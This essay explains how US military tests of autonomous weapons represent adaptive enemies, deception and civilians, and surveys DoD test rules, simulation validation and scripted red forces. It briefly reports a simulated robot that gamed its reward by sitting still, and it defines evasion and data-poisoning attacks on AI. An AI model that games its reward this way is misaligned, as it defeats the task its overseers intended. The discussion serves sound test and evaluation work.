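# How tests of military autonomy represent adaptive enemies, deception and civilians

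## What a test environment must represent besides the machine

Before armed forces rely on autonomous systems, they test them. These are machines whose software chooses some of their actions without a person directing each one. Testing an autonomous ground vehicle that searches villages for armed men, for example, requires a village, armed men and residents. The US Army has mock villages, such as the McKenna site at Fort Benning, Georgia. *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models* (Goerger, McGinnis and Darken, 2004) describes a computer model of that site, including its 28 buildings and its roads. A mock village has no inhabitants or enemy, so people have to play the residents and the armed men. The designers of the test must decide who plays them, what the players know about the vehicle and how much freedom they have.

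A vehicle's score depends on how the test's designers decide armed men and residents will behave. If the armed men stand in the street holding rifles while the residents stay indoors, a mediocre vehicle will do well. If the men hide their rifles under blankets and the street is full of farmers carrying hoes, the same vehicle with the same software may do badly. Neither score means much until somebody knows which version of the village is more like the one where the vehicle will be used.

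Testers call the vehicle the *system under test*. The *red force* is the people, equipment or software playing the enemy. A *role player* is someone the test organization hires or assigns to act as a civilian or a fighter. In *Representing Human Behavior in Military Simulations* (1997), a National Academies panel already wanted models of how opposing forces, own forces and a gray force of neutrals or civilians interact.

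### Real people, real equipment and software

The usual terms classify simulations by what is real in them. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines a *live* environment as one where real people operate real systems, a *virtual* one as one where real people operate simulated systems, and a *constructive* one as one where simulated people operate simulated systems. In a live version of the village test, soldiers with blank ammunition hide in the houses while role players walk about outside. In a virtual version, the soldiers sit at workstations and steer figures through a digital copy of the village. In a constructive version, software moves the armed men, the residents and the vehicle. Testers also mix the three, for instance by presenting simulated enemies to a real vehicle.

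The scheme has no name for simulated people operating real equipment, though a vehicle that drives itself around a real village comes close to that. Everything in the live version is physically real, but it is still called a simulation because no enemy forces take part, according to the defense news site Breaking Defense. The men in the houses work for the same government as the engineers.

*Developmental testing* helps developers improve a design. In *operational testing*, typical military users operate a system representative of the one that units will receive, under realistic combat conditions, and evaluators judge whether it works. For AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) includes live, virtual and constructive tools among the means of operational testing, partly because they let testers replicate a particular scenario. How realistic the conditions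 are depends heavily on the red force. The Department of Defense glossary defines a contested environment as one in which enemy activities "detect, disrupt, exploit, degrade, deny, deceive, or destroy" friendly capabilities. A test range can reproduce some of these activities with equipment alone, such as a jammer, but exploiting and deceiving require an opponent with goals of its own.

Red forces come in several kinds. *Benefits and Consequences of Automated Learning in Computer Generated Forces Systems* (Petty, 2003) describes *computer-generated forces* as simulated tanks, aircraft or infantry that a computer system creates and controls, sometimes with help from a human operator. A *scripted opponent* follows a plan or rules fixed before the trial. In *free play*, human opponents choose their own actions, within stated limits, to try to win. A *learned opponent* gets its behavior from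 machine learning or automated search, usually to defeat the system under test. If the search succeeds completely, it finds the *best response*, the behavior that does the most damage to one particular fixed system.

Testers have kept scripted enemies because an enemy that learns, though more realistic, makes results harder to explain. Petty wants computer-generated forces to be faithful to the doctrine of the army they represent and also plausibly human. He adds that analysts who use simulation to compare weapons or designs want repeatable runs, so that they can trace a changed result to its cause. If the red force learns something between two runs, nobody can be sure whether the vehicle's new software or the enemy's new habits changed the score. A learning opponent may also abandon doctrine while remaining recognizably human, or behave as no human would, which Petty calls "Martian." His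 objection is fair for controlled comparisons, but it has less force when the test is meant to show how the vehicle will fare against people who can learn and who don't know their own side's doctrine.

Testers seldom own the enemy's equipment. They work from a *validated threat*, a description or model of enemy equipment and tactics that an intelligence organization has approved for a stated use. When they cannot get the real item, they use a *threat surrogate*, equipment or software that stands in for it. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, describes how this can go wrong with an autonomous system. American F-22 and F-35 squadrons play enemy stealth fighters in tests, and human pilots flying against them can pretend that they are hostile. An autonomous fighter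 that holds its fire against an F-35 may have malfunctioned, or it may have correctly recognized a friendly aircraft. A test of the village vehicle would have the same problem if a soldier playing an enemy wore American boots.

Porter and colleagues propose relabeling test objects inside the machine's software, which they call an imperfect solution. If the software has a readable stage between perception and decision, engineers can change the label there, so that the machine treats a mannequin as a living person and a shipping container as a tank. This can test what the vehicle decides to do about an armed man, but not whether it would have recognized him, because the engineers have supplied the label.

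### Checking a radar and checking a person

A simulation goes through three checks before testers may rely on it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) defines *verification* as determining whether a model matches its developer's description and specifications. *Validation* is determining how accurately the model represents the real world, judged from its intended use, and *accreditation* is the official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose. If the specification has a simulated gunman take cover within two seconds of hearing a shot, verification checks that the simulated gunman does so, and validation checks whether real gunmen do. A digital village accredited for testing whether the vehicle gets stuck in alleys is not thereby accredited for testing whether the vehicle can tell a farmer from a gunman.

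Validation always compares a model with a *referent*, the official term for a codified body of knowledge about the thing the model represents. For a radar, the referent is a set of measurements, and physics lets engineers use each measurement to predict results under other conditions. In the simplest case, the strength of an echo is proportional to the target's radar cross-section (roughly, how large it appears on radar) and falls with the fourth power of distance. So if a radar picks up one aircraft at 160 kilometers, it should pick up another with a sixteenth of the cross-section at 80. An engineer can fly the smaller aircraft past the radar to check the prediction. If it fails, the engineer can correct the model and repeat the test with a radar that still behaves the same way.

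Official practice centers on this loop. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), model builders predict, test live and refine, and they may not validate a model with the data they used to build it. They may sometimes extrapolate to conditions without live data from physical law or other well-established knowledge, if they understand the model's limits and quantify the uncertainty. Officials may have to withhold accreditation for conditions that lack live data.

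A tester can record how a militia moved through a village last year, before it had encountered the vehicle. After an encounter, its members will discuss what the vehicle notices, where it stops and what it cannot climb, and they will change their behavior accordingly. Testers have no formula like radar's fourth-power law for predicting the new behavior from the old. Residents aren't trying to defeat the vehicle, but war changes when they go out, which roads they take, what they carry and whom they avoid, so a peacetime record of the village may no longer describe how they live.

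Goerger and colleagues explain in more technical terms why validation practices that suit physics do not suit behavior. Human thinking is nonlinear, so a small change in circumstances can produce a large change in conduct. The variables depend on one another, and there are too many for anyone to account for every interaction. Researchers also lack adequate measures of success, enough environmental data and a standard method. The common substitute is *face validation*, in which experts watch the model run and judge whether it looks reasonable, so the result depends partly on the experts' own judgment.

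The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects, and repeated runs help estimate it. Knowledge uncertainty comes from missing information, and only data from new conditions reduce it. Running a simulated village ten thousand times overnight can therefore show, to a fraction of a percent, how often the vehicle finds the simulated gunmen, but it can't show whether real gunmen resemble them.

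Both physical systems and people are partly knowable. The guidebook's example of knowledge uncertainty is a foreign weapon whose performance is unknown because intelligence is limited. People have plenty of regular habits, and Goerger and colleagues think behavioral research has gathered a great deal of data that modelers could use. For the village, I think the sharper difference between them is timing. A foreign missile already has a fixed range, even if no outsider has measured it, while a militia's response to a machine it has not yet encountered is still undetermined.

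One option is to validate only the physical parts of a combat model. In *Physics-based Aspects of Combat* (2019), the Dupuy Institute responded to an article that leaned toward this approach. It said the approach is fine for comparing weapon systems but limits validation to models without humans in them. In the village test, the models of the camera and engine would be checked well, but the models of the people would not be checked at all. DSIAC, a Defense Department information center, makes a similar point about autonomous systems that learn in simulation. Engineers call the drop in performance outside the simulator the *sim-to-real gap*, and in military use, part of that gap arises because the adversary is often impossible to model precisely.

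### Adaptation, deception and ordinary life

The people in the village place three separate demands on a test, and a test can meet one of them while missing the others.

An adaptive opponent changes its behavior in response to the system. For example, a vehicle might find a man behind a curtain on the first day, and by the end of the week there might be men behind walls and curtains everywhere. To represent this, a test needs repeated encounters and a red force that learns what happened in earlier ones and is allowed to act on it. Even a simulation that shows forces as dots on a map could capture a good deal of adaptation, as long as the red force can change its plans.

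Deception can succeed in a single encounter, against a system the enemy has never seen before. An armed man might hide his rifle in a bundle of firewood, or prop a dummy at a window and wait in the house opposite. Such tricks depend heavily on how things look, including in infrared if the vehicle has a thermal camera. If a simulation gives the vehicle a ready-made list of objects ("man, armed"), the firewood trick cannot work, however clever the red force is.

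Residents are in the test because the vehicle may hurt them, block their road, or mistake them for someone else. Unlike an enemy, most of them don't adapt in order to win or deceive in order to kill. Testers need to know their *pattern of life*, the regular movements and activities of a person or population, and how it changes when fighting comes near. It makes sense to ask for the worst an enemy could do, but the worst case is of limited help with residents. Testers need to know how common different behaviors are, such as how many men are out at dawn with long tools on their shoulders, how often a crowd is a wedding, and how many families run toward a vehicle rather than away from it.

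Adaptive enemies, deception and civilians also interfere with one another. An armed man who dresses as a farmer makes every farmer look more suspicious. If engineers tune a vehicle to detect him, it may endanger real farmers.

### Whom the vehicle's users may attack

Residents and fighters differ in law as well as in conduct. Under the rule of *distinction*, the parties to a war must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions set down this rule in 1977, and it also binds states outside the protocol as customary law. Lawful attacks can still harm civilians, but a separate rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to them is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

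Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A resident who fires on a patrol is taking a direct part, but one who sells bread to the gunmen is not. Lawyers disagree about cases in between, such as a civilian who drives ammunition toward the front, and about a man who farms by day and fights at night. Fighters can also gain protection during a battle. Nobody may attack a fighter who has clearly surrendered, been captured, or been put out of action by wounds or sickness, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to treat them as one.

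The law allows ruses such as camouflage and decoys, but the protocol prohibits perfidy, such as posing as a civilian to kill an enemy who trusts the disguise. Some real enemies do this anyway, so a red force that never did would represent them poorly.

A person's legal status can change quickly, which makes it awkward to represent in a test. A man with a rifle may be a lawful target, then a protected person a minute later, after he has dropped it and raised his hands. A trial leaves out such changes if every figure in the test village keeps one label, "enemy" or "civilian," throughout. To include them, designers have to write surrender, injury and doubt into the scenario and decide beforehand what the vehicle and its operators should do.

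### What different kinds of evidence can show

Official test rules set out what testers must do about enemies and civilians, but a rule can be in force for years without anyone having an accurate model of either. Theorists can work out what follows if an opponent knows the system and chooses freely, but their conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. In computer experiments, researchers can test one machine against thousands of opponents and measure how far its performance drops when the opponent changes, but they have measured that drop only in the simulator.

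Live exercises add human ingenuity, weather and mud, but they are limited by safety rules, few repetitions and participants who do not expect to be killed. Combat records describe real enemies, but a battle cannot be rerun for comparison, and the armies and companies that keep the records have reasons to exaggerate or withhold results. Investigations of accidents and mistaken strikes can reconstruct a single decision almost minute by minute. They usually begin after something has gone wrong, so they cannot by themselves establish an error rate.

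Mobility data and image studies are two further sources on civilians. Researchers can use mobility data, much of it from phones, to compare a simulated population's movements with those of an actual one before and during a war. The data do not show why anybody moved, and they leave out people who carry no phone. Image studies compare how well detection software performs on synthetic pictures of people and on photographs of real ones. They help in judging what the vehicle's camera can recognize, but are almost no help in predicting what the people in front of it will do next.

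## What US test rules require of simulated enemies and civilians

The main US rules for operational testing took effect on December 9, 2024. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 sets policy and assigns duties, and separate manuals give procedures for AI-enabled systems, for survivability and lethality, and for simulation. The instruction lists the AI manual as 5000.97, but the department published it as 5000.101. Guidebooks add advice, including the department's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025), which the developmental and operational test offices wrote together.

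These documents show what officials require but not whether any test team complied. The Pentagon's director of operational testing may approve exceptions for programs the director's office oversees.

### From an intelligence estimate to a test range

Suppose analysts learn that the militia near the village has bought a jammer that can cut the radio link between the vehicle and its operators. Instruction 5000.98 requires testers to use the latest intelligence, so the jammer belongs in the test whether or not the vehicle's engineers want it there. The instruction also requires program managers to plan for emerging and projected threats, and it puts an intelligence representative on the test planning team. For a major program, the usual starting document is a *validated online lifecycle threat report*, an intelligence assessment of the threats that a particular system is likely to face during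 its years in service.

The next step is a risk assessment, and the main source for it is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024). It covers *survivability*, roughly whether a system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission, and *lethality*, what a weapon does to its target. Planners work out which functions the mission depends on and how the jammer could interrupt them. If the analysts know only that the militia has some kind of commercial jammer, the planners should consider the whole family of such devices. Planners must update the assessment at each acquisition decision and as the threat changes.

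The testers then need a jammer. If they cannot get the type the militia uses, they need a surrogate or a software model of it, and they ask an intelligence organization to help set the criteria for accrediting the surrogate. Those criteria might cover the surrogate's power, its frequencies and how fast it can switch among them.

If the jammer exists only in software, two organizations judge the simulation. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on whether a simulation accurately represents foreign forces and their capabilities. An operational test agency, which belongs to one of the military services, accredits the simulation used in the operational test. The intelligence agency could therefore approve the jammer while the test agency rejected the simulation around it, perhaps because the software modeled radio waves poorly in narrow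 streets.

Under Department of Defense Manual 5000.102, the test agency sets its acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. The people who run the simulation list the conditions they will vary and the quantities they will compare with live data, such as the distance at which the jammer breaks the link. They must also describe any important condition they leave out, because a model that is valid in open fields may not be valid between stone walls. When they can't test the whole model, they may validate its parts and the connections between them. Guidance from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) puts more weight on whether the assembled model represents the real world adequately for its intended use.

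Some differences will remain, and the test plan has to list them. Under Manual 5000.99, planners describe how test conditions resemble and differ from the operational environment as the intelligence agencies define it. They also state which threats the team will portray and whether anyone has validated them. The manual's examples of limitations include a cap on signal strength to protect local communications. The plan for the village test should state that the vehicle will face a weaker jammer than the militia owns.

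Accreditation covers only one intended use, so another program that wants to use the same simulated jammer to test a drone must review whether the earlier validation applies.

This procedure lets anyone with access who doubts a result trace the simulated jammer back to its data sources and their dates, which the department requires modelers to record. It also prevents a program manager who needs a good score from quietly arranging a weak enemy, or a tester from inventing one that no army could field. Outsiders can check much less, because officials must protect any validation report that reveals a weakness an enemy could exploit, and a frank list of a test's shortcomings may well reveal one.

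### The F-35 against simulated air defenses

The F-35 stealth fighter needed validated simulated threats to finish its initial operational testing. US ranges had too few modern foreign air defenses to test the aircraft realistically, so the Navy built the Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River, Maryland, where pilots in simulated cockpits fight simulated aircraft and missile batteries. Pilots completed 64 scored trials there in September 2023, nearly five years after the operational test began.

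Sixty-four trials is a lot for a test of this kind, but too few to estimate a win rate precisely. If every trial were identical and the pilots won half of them, the true win rate could still be about 12 percentage points higher or lower, at 95 percent confidence. Real trials differ in mission and opponent, so the uncertainty about any one kind of mission is greater. More trials would reduce that uncertainty, but they would not show whether foreign commanders would switch their radars on and off as the simulated ones did.

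As in the village, simulated enemy equipment is easier to validate than a simulated enemy commander, because a real commander may change his habits after fighting an F-35. An F-35's pilot may also notice that the enemy is behaving oddly and try something else. An autonomous aircraft might not, so a simulation good enough for testing the F-35 could be too easy or misleading for testing its uncrewed successor. Under the rule on intended use, testers would have to examine that possibility before reusing the simulation.

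### How much freedom the enemy gets

DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, contains the department's clearest requirement to account for an enemy that adapts. The January 2023 edition, which Manual 5000.101 cites, requires testing and other measures to give enough confidence that autonomous weapons will work as expected in realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. A test in which the red force repeats one plan throughout would provide little evidence that a weapon will work against such adversaries.

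The Department of Defense's manuals are less specific about how to produce such an enemy. Manual 5000.101 tells planners to satisfy the directive where it applies but doesn't describe how a red force should adapt. Manual 5000.99 requires testers to represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action," meaning plans such as ambushing the vehicle at the bridge.

The most dangerous validated plan can differ greatly from the enemy's best response. Analysts can validate a plan only if they have thought of it and have some basis for attributing it to the enemy, such as doctrine or past conduct. The best response depends on the weaknesses of one particular vehicle. If the vehicle's software ignores anyone lying flat, the militia's most damaging tactic is to lie flat, but analysts would not find that plan in a record of how the militia fought before the vehicle arrived.

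Most of the items the manual lists under this requirement are equipment or physical effects. Testers must represent the capabilities and density of enemy weapons, the electromagnetic environment, chemical and biological agents, radiation and threats to satellites. They must also represent AI-based threats where relevant. Members of a cyber red team are the only attackers on the list who are clearly people making decisions.

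In cyber tests, the department wants that team to explore the system and learn as it goes, within limits set by safety, law and the test plan. The team uses weaknesses it already knew about and ones it has just found to disrupt the users' mission while it is under way. It also records what it tried, when, with which tool, and what happened. If an attack would be too expensive or impractical, testers may replace it with a simulated event, called a *white card*, and must report every one they use. The team is close to the adaptive enemy in the directive.

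The manual has no equivalent passage for the men in the village houses. It doesn't stop testers from letting them improvise, and an adversarial test is supposed to uncover new weaknesses in the presence of opposing forces. A test team could reasonably use validation to set the militia's size, possessions and knowledge, then let the players choose their moves, as in the free-play trials described in a later section. But a cautious official could just as reasonably object that nobody had validated the players' plan to lie flat.

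The manual also treats deception unevenly. It explicitly mentions decoys and *honeypots* (fake computer systems that lure intruders) only as equipment that protects American systems. Testers evaluating American weapons must consider enemy countermeasures, defenses and tactics. They must also report on the enemy's *signature management*, its control over what sensors can detect. A camouflage net would certainly count, and a rifle hidden in a bundle of firewood probably would too. The manual doesn't specify how hard testers should look for such tricks.

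The rules do provide for an enemy that changes over the years. Under Instruction 5000.98, testers plan further operational tests after a system is fielded, on a more flexible schedule for AI-enabled systems and for threats and tactics that evolve quickly. But analysts must first notice and validate a new tactic, and then testers must find a range, a budget and a date. If the militia changes its habits faster than that, each test will represent tactics it no longer uses.

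### The manual on AI-enabled systems

Manual 5000.101, the one devoted to AI, concentrates on *supervised learning*, in which software learns from labeled examples, such as thousands of pictures marked "rifle" or "hoe." It excludes *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. It also excludes *generative AI*, which produces text, images or other content, and "other advanced types" of AI. The Department of Defense said it would update the manual when test procedures for these methods matured.

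A vehicle that recognizes rifles with a supervised model therefore falls under the manual, but the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning that teaches the same vehicle how to move through an ambush. Instruction 5000.98 still requires testing such a vehicle against realistic threats. The exclusion also does not forbid a learned opponent, because software that plays the enemy in a test looks more like a simulation tool, which Manual 5000.102 covers. Despite excluding generative AI, the manual requires planners to allow for "hallucinations," which its glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

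For systems within its scope, the manual requires live fire testing to include attacks on the AI itself. In *data poisoning*, an attacker tampers with the data that developers use to train or check a model. *Interrogation* means questioning a system to obtain information from it, and *extraction* means retrieving specific information from data. *Evasion* is an attempt to manipulate or deceive the system so that it fails or gives a wrong answer.

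By that definition, the man with the firewood is carrying out an evasion attack, though people in the field more often use the term for digitally altered images. The requirement gives testers a good reason to include deception, but it does not specify who should attempt the evasion, how much they should know about the vehicle, or how many attempts they should get. One team might hang a patterned cloth on a wall for an afternoon, while another might give ten resourceful soldiers a month to hide from the vehicle. Both could claim to have included evasion, but only the second would have learned much about an adaptive enemy.

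The rules on data are more exact. Testers must keep an independent test set that shares no examples with the development data, and they must not show it to the developers, so that engineers can't tune the vehicle to the test. The set may contain real or synthetic data. It should include both familiar and new cases and allow for false or misleading inputs. Testers should enlarge it over time.

It has to draw on "pre-existing scenarios," however, and the manual's example is a defense planning scenario. This sensibly guards against testers writing a scenario to suit the result. But planners who wrote a scenario before anyone had fielded the vehicle could only guess how people would respond to it. The new examples in the test set can partly make up for this if testers take them from recent encounters. Changing only the weather and the camera angle would make the set more varied but leave the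 enemy's behavior the same.

The manual requires validation of a simulated environment to focus on how faithfully it represents the American system's performance and "environmental considerations." It is unclear whether that phrase covers the enemy. Instruction 5000.98 defines operationally relevant conditions to include terrain, vegetation, climate and opposing forces, so a careful tester could interpret it that way. But a hurried tester could validate only the vehicle and its physical surroundings, without checking whether the simulated enemy makes realistic decisions.

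Department of Defense Manual 5000.102 covers models of threats but gives no procedure for checking a simulated enemy's choices. It describes measuring uncertainty as estimating how closely results agree with the "physical phenomena" they represent, which suits the jammer much better than the person who decides when to switch it on. If live data are missing, the manual suggests expert review, comparison with more detailed models, and *sensitivity analysis*, in which modelers change an assumption and see how much the result changes. Testers could use this method to rerun the village scenario with gunmen who hide, flee or wait, and see how much the vehicle's score depends on that choice, without claiming to know what real gunmen would do.

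### Where civilians appear

The manual on AI-enabled systems does not mention civilians. Its passage on system safety has evaluators consider accidents and mistakes that could cause unnecessary harm to "users, equipment, or other systems," which does not cover a resident who steps in front of the vehicle. The manual does tell testers to assess the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires that systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences and that people can switch them off. Evaluators could consider residents under that principle, but the manual doesn't tell them to.

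Manual 5000.99 mentions civilians mostly as users of the radio spectrum. Planners list the transmitters that friendly, neutral and enemy parties operate for military, civilian or government purposes, because crowded frequencies can interfere with a weapon's communications. The manual also mentions airliners, because jamming satellite navigation during a test might disrupt nearby flights. The village's residents would appear in the plan if they operated radio transmitters, but the manual doesn't cover when they go out, what they carry or how they react to gunfire.

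The rules also cover civilians indirectly, by requiring testers of offensive weapons to evaluate collateral damage. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 defines collateral damage effects as damage "beyond the intended target boundary." If the vehicle fires at a gunman and a fragment hits his neighbor, the neighbor's injury counts. But if the vehicle mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle and hits only the farmer, an evaluator using this measure alone would record an accurate shot, because the farmer was the intended target.

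Directive 3000.09 covers the farmer better. It calls for measures to reduce failures that lead to *unintended engagements*, which include using force against people whom commanders and operators did not mean to attack. Some of the statistics in Manual 5000.101 would also reflect the mistake. *Precision*, for instance, is the share of the vehicle's "gunman" identifications that are correct, so each misidentified farmer lowers it. It also depends on how many farmers the testers include in the data. The manual calls for data that represent real operations but does not specify that number.

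Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 names no authority for models of civilian populations, so testers who want a realistic population also lack an obvious place to get one approved. The instruction makes the Defense Intelligence Agency responsible for models of foreign forces, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency for terrain, and the Defense Health Agency for medical models. The general duty to validate still applies to simulated residents, but the test organization has to find its own data and experts.

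### Who reviews the tests

Much of this depends on the testers' judgment, which DOT&E reviews for programs on its oversight list. It must approve the overall test strategy and the individual test plans before operational testing can begin. It also analyzes the results independently and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. Its staff can ask why an evasion test lasted only one afternoon, or why a simulated street had no civilians.

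In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The order did not relax any requirement in the manuals. A smaller staff can still confirm that a test plan has a section on threats and that the jammer has its accreditation papers, but it will have less time to learn a system well enough to notice that the red force never tried a tactic that would have defeated it.

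## How scripted enemy forces are built and checked

A software red force can try only the tactics that somebody has given it. The US military has several systems for building one. OneSAF (One Semi-Automated Forces) is an Army simulation for units of brigade size and below. JSAF (Joint Semi-Automated Forces) has supplied simulated troops and vehicles for large experiments by US joint commands. In both, software handles the details while a person at a workstation can give orders. AFSIM (Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling) comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to DSIAC (2023), people in every military branch use it to compare weapon concepts, refine tactics and help decide what to buy.

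### From a field manual to a program

A scripted enemy's behavior is usually based on doctrine, an army's official account of how it fights. Anderson and Henninger's *KA/KE Hybrid Document* describes how the OneSAF team was turning doctrine into software in 2002. For each task, a military expert filled in a standard form with the participants, their orders and the steps in sequence. The expert also listed *situational interrupts* (unexpected events that suspend or end the task) and *exit criteria* (the conditions under which the task is over).

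One example is an attack helicopter company. Scouts check the firing positions, the attack helicopters move in, and the scouts hand over targets. The company leaves when it has destroyed the targets or is running low on fuel or ammunition. Crews who come under ground fire react and continue the mission, but a helicopter with a casualty aboard returns to base. Engineers then broke each form down into simple behaviors, which they coded in Java and combined into larger ones.

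Many simulations run a task as a *finite-state machine*, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed number of states. JSAF's predecessor, ModSAF, worked this way. ModSAF's programmers listed the commands a simulated unit would accept in each state, the actions that followed each command, and the conditions that had to hold first, according to the National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998). A simulated guard might switch from watching to firing when a target comes within range, and back when he loses sight of it.

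A *behavior tree* does much the same job with a different layout. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) describes nodes at the tips that carry out actions or check conditions, and nodes above them that set the order. The program works from top to bottom and from left to right. For the guard, it might first check whether he is under fire and, if so, have him take cover. If not, it would check whether he has a target and, if so, have him shoot. Otherwise, he would stay on watch. AFSIM's scripting language supports several such techniques. Designers generally pick just one, and Kamrud (2015) points out in *Unified Behavior Framework for Discrete Event Simulation Systems* that this choice restricts what a simulated character can do.

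Designers also tie behavior to events in the scenario. For example, reinforcements might arrive at dawn or when the first vehicle crosses a bridge. Van Oijen, Toubman and Poppinga call this the traditional approach in *Effective Behaviour Modelling for Computer Generated Forces* (2019).

Designers add random draws to keep simulated soldiers from doing the same thing every time. The National Research Council describes a trainer for Marine rifle squads in which the simulated gunmen's tasks included engaging the enemy, seeking cover, looking around and running away. The program used rules to select possible tasks for the situation and give each a priority. When two tasks tied, it picked one at random, using odds that the designers had set. The designers could, for instance, make a gunman stand and fight seven times in ten.

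Sometimes a person makes the larger decisions. ModSAF's software could drive tanks and keep a platoon in formation, but a human controller planned and directed the unit's tactics. Petty notes that such a system learns whenever its operator improves, even if the code doesn't change. A test team that wants the same enemy in every run therefore has to keep the operator out of the runs or record every order the operator gives.

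All these methods share a difficulty that Choate's *Extending AFSIM with Behavioral Emergence* describes for AFSIM. Unless simple behaviors can combine into patterns that nobody wrote, the designer has to write a method for every combination of circumstances a character may encounter. Ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as being under fire or being wounded, make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make more than a million. In practice, designers write the cases they consider important and let a default cover the rest.

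### A platoon meets a robot scout

Suppose a test team writes a script for thirty militiamen defending the village bridge, and sends the vehicle ahead of an infantry company as a scout. The team might give the militia these rules:

| Event | Scripted reaction |
|---|---|
| A vehicle comes within 400 meters, in plain view | The platoon opens fire |
| Someone fires back | 70 percent of the time the men fight from cover; 30 percent of the time they fall back to the riverbank |
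| The vehicle disappears for a minute | The men return to watching the road |
| Ten men are dead or wounded | The platoon withdraws |

This is a respectable enemy by the field's standards. The thirty men have weapons, cover, a plan and a breaking point. But if the vehicle parks 450 meters away and keeps its camera on them for an hour, they go on watching the road. None of them moves to another house because the camera has been pointing at his window, crawls up behind the vehicle to find out whether its sensors cover the rear, or lets it pass and waits for the infantry. They also start each run with no knowledge of the vehicle from earlier runs.

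The village team also has to decide how the scripted militia classifies the vehicle. The Army's Close Combat Tactical Trainer, a set of networked combat simulators from the 1990s, had a default target order for its attack helicopters: air defense weapons, command vehicles, tanks, engineer vehicles, then troop carriers. The list doesn't include small robots. If the team uses the list and classifies the robot as a troop carrier, the militia will fire antitank rockets at it, but if the team leaves it out, the militia may ignore it. Either choice could change the vehicle's score more than a year of work on its camera would.

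If engineers then tune the vehicle over 10,000 runs, rewarding it for locating the militia without getting hit, it will probably learn to stop at about 410 meters. The team can make that harder by randomly choosing the range at which the militia opens fire, between 300 and 500 meters, but the vehicle can then learn to stop just beyond 500. Random draws make the next run unpredictable, but the odds can still be worked out over many runs. After 1,000 exchanges of fire, anyone counting could estimate the 70 percent chance of a fight to within about three percentage points.

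The vehicle can also learn a worse lesson, that silence means safety. Suppose the bridge is undefended in half of the runs, and the militia, when present, always opens fire by the time the vehicle is 300 meters away. A vehicle that gets within 250 meters without being fired on can then be certain that nobody is there. Against real fighters who hold their fire until 50 meters, the chance of an ambush at that point would still be one in two. The vehicle would have learned a rule that is sound in the simulator but might get it destroyed at a real bridge.

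Petty saw a simpler case in his own early work. A simulated robot was supposed to explore hostile terrain, but its software learned to avoid damage by sitting still for as long as the simulation's rules allowed, so it survived longer and explored less. Doyle and Portrey, contractors working with the Air Force Research Laboratory, warn in *Are Current Modeling Architectures Viable for Rapid Human Behavior Modeling?* (2011) that human trainees may also learn to game a predictable simulation and take the bad habits into the field. In many research and training simulators, they write, a scripted enemy aims and fires at a preselected opponent as soon as it perceives any opponent. A pilot who noticed this could send a wingman in first as bait.

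### Complaints about realism

Military users were unhappy with such forces long before engineers tuned robots against them. The National Research Council's panel reported in 1998 that users did not find simulated people realistic enough for their intended uses. The panel relied on workshop presentations, briefings and informal conversations, so its finding reflects users' opinions and doesn't measure how realistic the simulations were. The users' needs included forces that were less predictable, so that trainees couldn't exploit their patterns, and behavior that varied through reasoning as well as chance.

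According to the panel, ModSAF had no underlying model of human behavior, so programmers had to code every reaction by hand. The doctrine-based forces in the Close Combat Tactical Trainer worked reasonably well for small units but were hard to extend to larger ones. In many computer wargames, simulated commanders made the ideal decision according to doctrine, regardless of fatigue, fear or poor training.

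The most ambitious system the panel discussed used 5,200 rules to fly simulated aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War, a large 1997 exercise. Its developers had left out some ordinary habits of pilots, such as staying away from known missile sites, and proposed adding them. A developer of a related system, which simulated the commander of a helicopter company, said that reactions to unexpected events were the hardest thing to program. That team was also extending its system piece by piece, and the panel observed that nobody was actively pursuing a general solution, such as a truly adaptive model of human problem solving. Piecemeal additions work for habits that pilots already have, but not for habits that an enemy has yet to form.

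Six years later, a group from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States found in TTCP's *Human Performance Modeling in Military Simulation* (2004) that military organizations seldom wrote explicit requirements for models of human performance. When they did, they rarely included a measure for deciding whether a model had met them. The report also describes broad agreement among military simulation organizations that their simulations were not faithful enough, particularly in representing people. The missing measures seem the more serious problem, because a buyer who asks for "realistic" enemies without defining the word has no grounds for rejecting what is delivered.

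In *Computer Generated Forces' Realism Enhancement* (2010), Canadian defense researchers Abdellaoui, Bourassa and colleagues objected to the reliance on doctrine itself. They argued that existing systems suited the Cold War, if one assumed that everyone follows standard procedures, but that experts seldom follow procedures to the letter because nobody can write one for every eventuality. Their earlier comparison of such systems had found very limited artificial intelligence. They proposed a separate module that would temporarily take control of a simulated soldier or vehicle, weigh its competing needs and learn when results differed from expectations. They presented only a design, so their claim that it would help remains an argument.

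Some newer scripted forces are much more flexible. Reinisch, Ruther and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-Generated Forces Team Behavior within Air Combat Simulations*, describe a team of simulated red fighters that infers its opponents' intentions from imperfect sensor data. The software estimates risks and opportunities for each aircraft, each group and the whole team. If an aircraft's risk exceeds a set limit, or it can no longer do its task, it looks for another maneuver. If none is suitable, its group needs a new plan. Designers can give an uncrewed aircraft a higher risk limit than a crewed one.

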